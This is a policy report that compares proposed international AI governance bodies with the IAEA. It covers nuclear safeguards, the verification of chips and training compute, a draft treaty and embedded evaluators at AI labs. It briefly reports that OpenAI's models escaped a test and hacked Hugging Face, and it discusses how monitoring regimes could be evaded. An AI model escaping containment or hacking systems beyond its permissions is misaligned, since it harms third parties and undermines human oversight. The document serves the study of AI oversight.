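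Governments' reluctance to pay would have made an agency hard to create in 2024, but it does not mean the world could do without one. The HLAB seems to have understood this, because it described what might strengthen the case for an agency: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, or signs of superintelligence. An agency might then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify compliance, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses.

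This plan is weak because it gives nobody the job of deciding when a threshold has been crossed. The HLAB suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question, and left any decision to member states. But the panel has no right to see what happens inside a company. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked another company. This was at least relevant to the containment threshold, but the HLAB's plan includes no formal review that it could have triggered. The HLAB itself warned that governments may respond too late if they wait for a threat to emerge.

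*AI Global Governance* (2024), by the civil society groups GPD and ECNL, criticises the HLAB's interim report for listing existing institutions without assessing how well they work or how they affect human rights. The final report discusses bodies such as ICAO and the IAEA at greater length and says that none is a perfect model, but it still focuses on what each did well. A government deciding whether to fund an agency would want to know more about where these bodies failed.

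### A dangerous discovery before a release

Suppose a developer in state A plans to release a model in 60 countries in ten days. Its staff discover that the model can break into the software that controls pumps at many water utilities. The developer is under pressure to release on time, and no law in state A requires a delay.

If the only international institution is a convening body, the other 59 governments may hear nothing, because the developer has no duty to tell anyone and the next meeting may be months away. If state A chooses to warn the others, the secretariat can arrange an emergency call and the governments can ask the company to wait, which it might do if it cares about its reputation.

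A standards body helps only if it has already written a good standard for testing hacking ability. The developer can then measure the problem in a way that others will trust. The standard may also recommend holding back any model above a certain score, though the developer can ignore it. If no standard exists, the body can't write one in ten days, since even the ITU's benchmark, which was developed fairly quickly, took nine months.

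A certifier's powers depend on what it certifies. One that approves models could withhold its certificate, and countries that require the certificate could block the release. The IAIO would certify states and would not examine the model. If state A were certified, its regulator could stop the release by refusing a licence, which it cannot do under the law in this example. If the regulator allowed the release, the IAIO could later withdraw state A's certificate, and other members could restrict trade. That threat might make the regulator more careful, but the penalties would come too late to help the utilities.

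An inspectorate with access to the company could examine the test results, repeat the test and warn all 60 governments. It is the only one of the four that could discover the problem if the company tried to hide it, but only if inspectors knew where to look. It could stop the release only if its members had given it that power. Warning the governments would also be risky, because some of them might want to use the flaw to attack another country's water supply.

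The most urgent job is to fix the pump software before the model, or another like it, reaches the public. A small incident desk with a secure line to the software's maker could start the same day, even without the power to inspect or punish. But utilities often take months to install a fix, so someone would still have to persuade or order the model's developer to delay its release.

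## What does the IAEA do, and how do the three sets of proposals compare with it?

The inspectorate was the only body in the last example that could have caught a developer hiding a dangerous result. The IAEA is the best-known international inspectorate, but only roughly 200 of its approximately 2,560 employees inspect sites, according to Trevor Findlay's chapter in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), although people who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually have inspections in mind. The agency had also been open for 13 years before the treaty that made inspections compulsory for most countries came into force.

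### How the agency arose

In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the UN, under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the world's nuclear industry, from uranium mines to reactors. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first and insisted on keeping its veto, and the negotiations failed.

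Seven years later, in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan. The advanced nuclear countries would hand over some of their nuclear material to an agency, which would supply it to others for medicine, farming, research and electricity. This would leave less material for bombs, and countries that received help might not feel the need to build bombs of their own. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed the idea in secret, and a small group of states drafted the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, in Washington. The agency opened in 1957.

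The shared store of nuclear material never came about. The United States and then the Soviet Union preferred to supply other countries directly, and more governments started their own nuclear programmes. The agency turned instead to checking how countries used nuclear material. These checks were voluntary at first, and took place mainly when a supplier wanted reassurance that a customer was not misusing what it had bought.

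The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) changed this when it came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and had to accept IAEA safeguards (accounting, surveillance and inspection) on all their peaceful nuclear material. The treaty did not require the same of the five members it recognised as nuclear powers: China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have since let the agency inspect some civilian sites, which it picks from lists they supply. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, but as IAEA members they can sit on the agency's board and judge countries that did. Findlay advises the founders of an AI agency to avoid any such permanent division into "haves" and "have nots".

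### Promotion and control

The agency's two jobs under its Statute are to help atomic energy contribute more, and sooner, to "peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Rafael Grossi, the director general, addressed both at its annual conference in September 2026. He praised the "silent work" of the inspectors and the experts who train cancer doctors in Africa, and cited estimates that the world's nuclear power capacity could more than triple by 2060, according to UN News' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026).

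An agency that promotes nuclear power may be slow to warn countries about its dangers. The US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the commission both promoted and regulated the industry. But technical help gives governments with no interest in nuclear weapons a reason to accept inspections. Findlay describes this as a bargain between richer and poorer countries that can determine whether a new agency succeeds. The IAEA had 180 member states by September 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*, and it would probably have far fewer if it offered only inspections.

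The IAEA's compulsory inspections cover weapons, not accidents or terrorism. The treaties on nuclear safety and security commit states only to do their best. The agency publishes recommended standards, sends teams of experts to assess how countries apply them, and holds review conferences. Governments did not accept compulsory safety inspections even after the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Findlay believes that the voluntary standards and visits have improved how states behave, but warns that such standards tend to fall to the level the least willing country will accept.

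Most AI principles address accidents, unfairness and careless use, which have more in common with reactor safety than with secret bomb programmes. An agency that handled AI safety the way the IAEA handles nuclear safety would have no right to enter a laboratory.

### Safeguards, step by step

A state first signs a safeguards agreement with the agency and declares what nuclear material it has, how much, and where. Before any material arrives at a facility, the state must describe the facility, including its layout and how material will move through it. Full safeguards start only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they do not cover mines. Findlay writes that mining companies pressed governments in Australia, Canada and Belgium for an exemption.

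The next step is accounting. Each site consists of one or more areas with their own books, much like the branches of a bank. At the end of a period, usually about a year, the operator measures everything in the area. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the formula for the difference between the books and the measurement:

*Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

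At an ordinary nuclear power station, fuel arrives and leaves in whole assemblies that inspectors can count. The difference between the records and the count should be zero, and any other result means that somebody has made a mistake or taken something. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, the difference is almost never zero, because no instrument is exact and some material sticks to the pipes.

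To judge whether a gap matters, the agency uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture. Cochran (2005) argues in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that they are about eight times too high, because a skilled designer needs much less.

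Inspectors cannot stay at every site, so they leave seals and cameras behind. If a seal on a container is intact, they don't need to measure the contents again. The agency calls the unbroken record that seals and cameras provide "continuity of knowledge". If a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure again, but the break does not prove theft, since a worker may have knocked the seal off.

During an inspection, inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count and weigh items, and send samples to a laboratory. They also wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths to collect particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than its government admits. The glossary's list of ways to cheat suggests what inspectors look for. A state might falsify records, replace real fuel with dummy fuel, borrow material from another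 site for the day of the visit, or obstruct the inspectors.

The agency also aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month. It estimates that a well-prepared state could turn either metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. Cochran found this goal puzzling, because a month is longer than a state would need but still too short for diplomats to do much. The agency's stated aim is to deter governments "through the risk of early detection"; it cannot promise to stop a bomb and does not claim to.

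If the inspectors find something that the state cannot explain, the director general reports it to the 35-member Board of Governors. The board can find the state in non-compliance by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. It can then cut off technical help and report the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The council's five permanent members do have a veto, and they are the same five states that the NPT excused from compulsory safeguards. When the IAEA was founded in 1957, the Soviet Union therefore kept the veto over punishment that the Baruch Plan would have removed.

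### Why accounting is not enough

A plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel shows the limits of accounting. Suppose it handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the amount that Japan's Rokkasho plant could produce according to Greenpeace's *Risks to soar with new Japanese nuclear plant* (2002). It starts the year with 500 kg, adds 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg. According to its records, 600 kg should remain, but the operator measures 560 kg, which leaves 40 kg, or five significant quantities, missing.

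A gap of 40 kg may also be only measurement error. If the measurements are off by 1% of what passes through the plant, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Suppose that 80 kg is one standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a result strays by chance, and that the agency accepts one false alarm in every 20 annual balances. It then cannot raise the alarm until its accounts show about 130 kg missing. A government that took exactly that much would have an even chance of going undetected. For the agency to have a 19 in 20 chance of detecting the loss, the government would have to take about 260 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs.

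Balancing the plutonium accounts every month makes missing material easier to detect, because the measurement error for one month's plutonium is less than 7 kg. But the operator has to stop and measure far more often, and instruments that always read slightly high or low produce errors that add up over the year. A government could also try to avoid detection by taking only one kilogram a month.

These numbers are realistic. Cochran put the usual discrepancy at such plants at 0.5% to 1% of the fuel that passes through, and concluded that a country with a large plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection. This conclusion rests on the accounts alone. Cameras, seals and radiation detectors at the exits cover part of the gap, because a person who carries plutonium through a door may set off a detector even if the loss is too small to show in the accounts. The accounts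 also catch some losses that these devices miss.

### What it costs

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other on-site checks in 191 states. It kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026, which members fund through compulsory dues, is €442.1 million, according to its programme and budget. Voluntary contributions and other income bring the agency's total resources to €759 million. The IAEA's calculation of members' dues shows that about €172 million of the regular budget goes to safeguards. This safeguards spending is more than twenty times the minimum Wyckoff thought a new AI body would need to survive, and it pays for checks on an industry with a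 fairly small number of large, fixed sites.

Members do not always pay their compulsory dues on time. In a statement on the agency's accounts for 2025, the EU complained that members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the year's regular budget, and warned of a serious risk that the agency would run short of cash. The United States provides up to a quarter of the regular budget, so late payment by one government can disrupt inspections everywhere. The budget has also barely grown in real terms since 1985, according to Findlay, although the amount of material under safeguards keeps rising.

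### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme. Part of it was close to research sites that the IAEA was already inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). In the agency's terms, inspectors could verify that Iraq's declaration of its material was correct, but they had few means of verifying that it was complete.

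The IAEA partly succeeded in North Korea. In 1992 its samples did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. Inspectors concluded that the government was hiding past production, but they could not find out how much. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites, and the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. In 1994 North Korea became the only country that Findlay records as ever leaving the IAEA, though it let some inspectors stay under a deal with the United States. After that deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors, announced that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006.

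The agency began redesigning its system in 1993. Existing agreements allowed some of the changes, but others needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must report on much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines and certain research and manufacturing. It must also let inspectors visit more places, often at short notice, and take samples there. The University of Vienna's *Glossary* gives the main aim as assurance about "both declared and possible undeclared activities".

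With this access, the agency can reach what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all the nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use. It first reached this conclusion for a country in 1999. For countries without the protocol, it usually concludes only that the material it knows about remains in peaceful use.

The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary. According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force by the end of June 2025. In 2024, Findlay listed Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia among the notable exceptions. The governments that most worry their neighbours can therefore avoid the closest inspections, although other countries can at least treat a refusal as a reason to look harder.

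Iraq is also a case where the inspectors were right and governments ignored them. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme there. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later and also found no evidence of one.

### Iran

Iran's case is the most current and the most difficult for the agency. The government built an enrichment plant at Natanz that outsiders learned of only in 2002, and the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. Under a 2015 agreement with the major powers, Iran accepted unusually close monitoring. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began cutting back the monitoring in 2021.

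In June 2025 the IAEA (2025) could not confirm that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful, and its board found the country in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. Verification stopped as soon as the attacks began.

The agency last put Iran's most worrying stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which would need little further enrichment to reach the 90% that weapons designers prefer. The stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Grossi has also warned that it could be enough for ten bombs. Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month, but they have not seen it since June 2025.

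The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had spared. They stopped work again in February 2026, the month the United States and Israel launched new strikes. In June the IAEA (2026) reported that it could exercise its rights in Iran only at the Bushehr power station. This was still true that autumn. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

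Earlier that month, Iran had told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and asked the agency to protect its data. Iran's legal duties still apply, and the agency says it is ready to return at short notice. But a government that expects more bombs has a practical reason to hide its uranium, because an attacker could use an honest declaration to choose targets. The agency does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the first strikes began.

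The Security Council has not solved the problem. Its earlier resolutions against Iran were back in effect by November 2025, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025), but a year later the inspectors were still waiting to return. The agency knew what it could no longer monitor and said so publicly, which is valuable, but it had no way to regain access.

The agency's routine successes get much less attention than these famous failures. The IAEA reported that for 2024 it drew conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 had an outdated type of agreement meant for countries with little or no nuclear material. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspections helped limit the spread, as did American security guarantees, export controls and the expense of building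 a bomb, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

### The proposals side by side

The table uses Kerry and colleagues' network model and Erdélyi and Goldsmith's International Artificial Intelligence Organization (IAIO) because neither Brookings nor the ACM has itself proposed an international body for AI. The ITU column shows what that agency can already do about AI.

| | IAEA | Brookings network model | Erdélyi and Goldsmith's IAIO | ITU |
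|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Its 1957 Statute, the NPT, and a safeguards agreement with each state | None of its own; each body in the network keeps its own | An informal agreement between governments, perhaps a treaty later | Its own treaties, which do not regulate AI |
| Members | 180 states | Varies: 7 countries in the G7, 44 in the OECD's group, 193 in the UN | Governments, with advice from industry and universities | 194 states, and over 1,000 companies and other organisations |
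| Power to demand evidence | Yes, from states with safeguards agreements; more under the Additional Protocol | None internationally; some national regulators and the EU have it | None | None over AI |
| Response to violations | The board can find non-compliance, cut off help and go to the Security Council | National penalties, or public criticism | None at first | None for ignoring a voluntary standard |
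| Benefits offered | Help with nuclear power, medicine and farming | Compatible rules, shared research, UN help for poorer countries | Guidance for lawmakers and more consistent rules | Common standards, training and a say in writing them |

Suppose a government declared that none of its companies was training an AI model above some agreed size. A body with the IAEA's powers could ask for records and send inspectors, if AI has anything they can usefully count. In the network, another country's regulator might know that the declaration was false, but only if the company also did business there. Members of Erdélyi and Goldsmith's IAIO could discuss the declaration, and the ITU could offer a standard way of measuring the models, but neither body could find out whether the declaration was true.

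Kerry and colleagues deliberately left this power out, and rely on national governments and the EU for enforcement. Its absence therefore matters most in countries without a strong regulator. The network also has no equivalent of the Board of Governors, which can rule against a member by majority vote. Allen and West wanted site inspections that would cover military AI. The IAEA is least helpful as a precedent there, because it does not inspect the weapons of the nuclear powers.

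Erdélyi and Goldsmith would have liked the IAIO to have stronger powers, but thought that states would refuse them at first. The IAEA is a more encouraging example than the GATT for a body that hopes to gain binding powers later, because compulsory safeguards came just 13 years after it opened. But the IAEA already had a treaty and inspectors by then, and governments had to negotiate the NPT separately. The IAIO would have started without a treaty or inspectors, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith did not say what bargain would persuade states to accept inspection.

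The ITU has the treaty, staff and near-universal membership that the other two proposals lack, but its leaders have not sought the power to inspect AI companies or punish anyone. It therefore has little in common with the IAEA's safeguards department, but is fairly similar to the IAEA's nuclear safety work, which also relies on recommended standards and technical help. Such an approach might satisfy a government that wants AI developers to follow good practice, but it would not satisfy one that suspects a rival of lying.

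The ITU has an advantage over the IAEA in that companies can join it. The IAEA has limited the nuclear industry's role in its work since the 1950s, when governments ran almost all of the industry. Findlay considers this a flaw and thinks an AI body should include companies from the beginning, perhaps on the model of the International Labour Organization, where employers and trade unions are represented alongside governments. But joining does not oblige a company to open its records, and the companies with the most to hide could use their membership to argue against inspections.

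The IAEA can suspend technical help to a member that breaks the rules, although this matters little to a country such as Iran, which has its own scientists. None of the three proposed AI bodies has a plan for withdrawing benefits. Trager and colleagues' separate IAIO comes closer to the IAEA on this point, because its members would restrict trade with states that failed its audits.

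## Could an agency check AI as the IAEA checks nuclear material?

An inspector could count the chips that companies use to train AI, monitor how hard those chips work, and test the resulting models. Counting chips is fairly similar to counting nuclear fuel. The other two tasks are harder, because the same chips can do harmless or dangerous work, and a model's abilities can't be measured as simply as weight.

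### Why chips stand in for uranium

Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. A finished model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, whereas a chip is a physical object that costs tens of thousands of dollars. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats chips as the main thing to track.

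Few companies can make these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. An agency could therefore begin its records at the factory, before the chips reach their many buyers. This advantage may not last, since China is building its own supply chain.

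Stealing 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kg short, but a company can use its chips for a forbidden training run and still have every chip. An agency therefore has to check the work the chips do as well as the chips themselves. That work is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations.

A limit on operations is only a rough substitute for a limit on danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that an international body might ideally approve a system based on a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe. Researchers can agree on how to count operations, but they do not yet understand AI safety well enough to agree on what a good safety case contains.

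### What an operation count reveals

Suppose an inspector finds a data centre with 10,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick. Over 30 days, the centre uses 40% of this capacity:

*10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations*

The most powerful models of 2024 took about that many operations to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, so the centre could have trained one in a month. It would need more than nine months to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which California's SB 53 applies.

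The inspector can count the chips almost exactly and look up their speed, but the 40% is much less certain. If the true figure were 20%, the total would be halved, and if it were 60%, the total would be 50% higher. Electricity use helps narrow the range because busy chips draw more power, but such estimates may catch only large violations. The term "operation" also needs a definition, since chips work faster when they use less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues propose counting in two ways and taking the higher total.

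Inspectors could not tell from the count whether the centre had spent the month training one large model, training a hundred small ones, or answering customers' questions with a model that already existed. They would have some physical clues. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model have to exchange data much faster than chips that only run one, so an agreement could require slow connections in any data centre that is not supposed to train models.

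The number of operations also doesn't measure what a model can do. Two developers can each use 10²⁵ operations and produce very different models, because their data and methods differ. To find out whether a model can help somebody attack a power grid, an inspector has to test it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by ability, but they want to stop a dangerous model before it exists, and nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

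### The IAEA's tools, one by one

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. For each tool, Krawec considers how hard an AI version would be to build, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. Krawec takes no side on whether to create an "IAEA for AI", an idea many people reject because AI and nuclear energy are so different in general.

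The most promising method is a database of public information. The IAEA's version automatically searches for news, government publications, scientific papers and social media posts about nuclear activity, and updates twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and ranks items by apparent relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard them, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. An AI version could collect model announcements, patents, leaks and shipping records for chips. Krawec rates it highly feasible, since independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

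Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, or report every month instead of every year. AI developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec would like developers to add incidents, audits and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Companies might agree in the hope of avoiding stricter laws, but they could stop whenever they liked.

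The third tool is the physical inventory, the itemised list of nuclear material on which the IAEA bases its accounting. For AI, a data centre would list its chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, and send the list confidentially to an agency. Krawec considers this sound in concept but gives it a low rating because no agency has the power to demand such a list.

The tools with higher ratings would generally reveal less. A database of public information contains only what someone has already disclosed, while an inventory covers what a company may prefer to keep private. Krawec's objection to the inventory is political rather than technical, so its rating could change quickly if governments created an agency with the necessary powers.

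The tools are also more useful together. The IAEA compares what a state declares with what inspectors find and what other sources suggest. If a developer reported 20,000 chips while shipping records pointed to 50,000, an AI agency would know to inspect that developer first.

Other IAEA methods also have AI equivalents. The last column of this table is a judgement drawn from the survey and the draft agreement, not one of Krawec's ratings.

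| IAEA method | Nearest AI equivalent | How useful the equivalent would be |
|---|---|---|
| Seals on containers | Chip serial numbers and signs of tampering | Good for showing that nobody has moved or altered a chip |
| Cameras | Cameras in data centres | Good for movements of equipment, but a camera cannot see what a chip computes |
| Measuring material again | Repeating a computation that the operator declared | Promising, because it checks what the chips were doing |
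| Swabs for tiny particles | None | A finished training run leaves no dust on the walls |
| Satellite images | Images of buildings and their waste heat | Good for the largest data centres |
| Visits at short notice | The same | Good, if the country lets the inspectors in |

### Looking from outside, going in, and asking the chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes ten ways to detect data centres and training runs that are larger than an agreement allows. Wasil and colleagues group the methods by whose cooperation they need.

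Five of the methods need no help from the country under suspicion. Other governments can study satellite images, electricity use, customs records and large payments, and they can encourage insiders to talk. Insiders may be the most valuable source. Wasil and colleagues' case studies of other treaties describe how defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which had gone undetected under a treaty without inspections. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and an AI agreement could offer similar rewards.

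Three more methods require visits. At a data centre, inspectors would compare chips with the declared list and read records of their activity. At a chip factory, they could work out the maximum output from the floor space and the number of printing machines. At an AI developer, they would review code, check that safeguards work as promised and interview staff. The IAEA has long inspected sensitive sites, but an AI agency would need many more inspectors who understand software.

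The last two methods would build features into chips to report either their location or a forbidden use. Nvidia has set a modest precedent by selling graphics chips that could detect when their owners were mining a cryptocurrency. Such features could spare companies many visits and keep more of their work private, but a large number of existing chips lack them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing features able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years, and they had seen little progress since the estimate was published.

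Wasil and colleagues do not expect any single method to be reliable and recommend combining several. They also leave important questions for later research, including how to check the use of a finished model and how to confirm that developers carry out required safety tests. Most AI principles concern these things. None of the ten methods would show whether a bank's lending software treats applicants fairly, or whether the bank can explain its decisions.

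### A draft agreement with inspectors in the building

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed plan for using such checks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, and believe that AI much smarter than people would probably destroy humanity if anyone built it with today's knowledge. Their draft agreement, from November 2025, would therefore stop the development of more capable general AI, perhaps for decades. A government that wanted something milder could still borrow its checks, which work as follows:

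1. Within 120 days, each country registers every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register gives the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. Countries update it at least every 90 days.
2. These chips stay in, or move to, sites that the country has declared. A country that wants to move chips gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval.
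3. Inspectors monitor chip factories, so that new chips enter the register as soon as they exist.
4. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations are illegal. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer shows its code and data to the agency in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site both have to approve in writing.
5. At declared sites, inspectors, cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic check what the chips do. If the agency cannot tell, the chips go off.

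The data centre in the earlier example would pass the lower limit in about 42 minutes and the upper one in about three days.

This is more intrusive than nuclear safeguards in one respect. The IAEA can usually learn how much nuclear material a plant has without studying the owner's trade secrets, but an inspector who reads a developer's training code sees much of what makes the company valuable. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away and requires a log of what they look at, but they will still remember what they saw. It also allows more limited access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, such as military data centres, which are probably the sites a suspicious rival would most want to see.

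Finding the chips is another problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find sites with 100,000 H100s and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. At the rate in the example, 1,000 chips would reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in a month. So satellites alone would not be enough, and the system would depend heavily on sales records, local police and people willing to report what they know.

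### Why a fixed limit weakens

A limit on training operations becomes less effective as developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer operations, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year, close to the rate that Ho and colleagues cited. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, well below the threshold for the draft agreement's ban.

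The groups of chips that inspectors have to watch would shrink at the same rate. To keep the same control over abilities, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the operations needed by about as much as two years of usual progress. Another advance like that could make a limit out of date before most parliaments had approved the treaty containing it.

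In the draft agreement, the agency's head could immediately lower the limits for 30 days in an emergency, after which the United States and China would have to agree to the change. But if training methods kept improving, even ordinary computers would eventually be a concern. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research that makes training more efficient, though they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think interviews and whistleblowers could help enforce this, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. That is still many people, and finding out what they are thinking about is much harder than counting what is in a building.

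### How much time would a warning leave?

Wasil and colleagues want warnings to be reliable and to arrive before a country gains any real advantage from cheating. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of the most dangerous material within a month. In the example, 10,000 chips could cross the draft agreement's ban threshold in three days, so a register that countries update every 90 days would be too slow to serve as a warning. The draft therefore puts inspectors and instruments on the site permanently.

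How long other countries have to respond also depends on what a cheating country already owns. If the world destroyed its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed, and others would almost certainly notice. But everyone would lose the medical research, translation and other benefits that the chips make possible. Scher and colleagues would accept a shorter warning and keep the chips, but gather them in fewer places, where other countries could monitor them and, if necessary, disable them.

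Wasil's main concern in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024) is that somebody has to act on a warning, however early it comes. Like the IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) relies on the Security Council and the most powerful countries to punish serious violations. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the chemical weapons treaty, but stricter measures failed at the Security Council, where Russia, which has a veto, supported Syria. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat at the OPCW and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

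Wasil also thinks it unrealistic to expect countries to comply forever. New leaders can abandon agreements, as happened when the United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, and a country that has behaved well for decades can become hostile. Governments agreed to create the IAEA after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when AI will become a comparable threat.

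Wasil still supports inspections. The article discusses a joint international laboratory, an idea that Ian Hogarth of Britain's AI Safety Institute and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have supported in different forms. Researchers would work on the most advanced AI in this secure laboratory, and nobody would be allowed to do such work elsewhere. An agreement might hold for 10, 30 or 50 years, and the laboratory would use that time to learn how to build the technology safely. This gives an agreement a more realistic purpose than permanent prohibition. Countries would still need inspectors to make sure that nobody was running a rival project.

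Wasil also describes the OPCW's "challenge inspections", which can begin within 12 hours of notice, fast enough to interrupt a three-day training run. But a government has to request one, and the Russian case suggests that governments may be unwilling to.

The draft agreement partly answers Wasil by giving the United States and China control from the start. Each would run its own checks, so neither would have to trust the agency's. This should work well against a smaller country that breaks the rules, but it would work badly if the United States or China broke them, because their joint council can act only if both agree. The other country would be left to its own threats and sanctions.

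Harack (2025) is more hopeful, finding in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments have workable ways to check many kinds of AI agreement. Research now could make the checks cheaper and protect more secrets, which might make governments more willing to sign. Harack expects severe political difficulty with detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Better technology addresses the complaint that nobody could detect a violation, but it doesn't help much with Wasil's deeper worry that a powerful country may be caught and carry on anyway.

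### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two leading developers began letting outsiders work in their offices, which gives some idea of how inspections of an AI company might go. Outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before its release, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues is too late. The problem that led OpenAI's models to hack Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

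Anthropic was the first company to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was getting this access. Six people received company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic does not pay METR and cannot veto its reports, but it can require METR to remove some kinds of information. The company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work inside large banks.

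The first result came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which inspectors could not determine by counting chips. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

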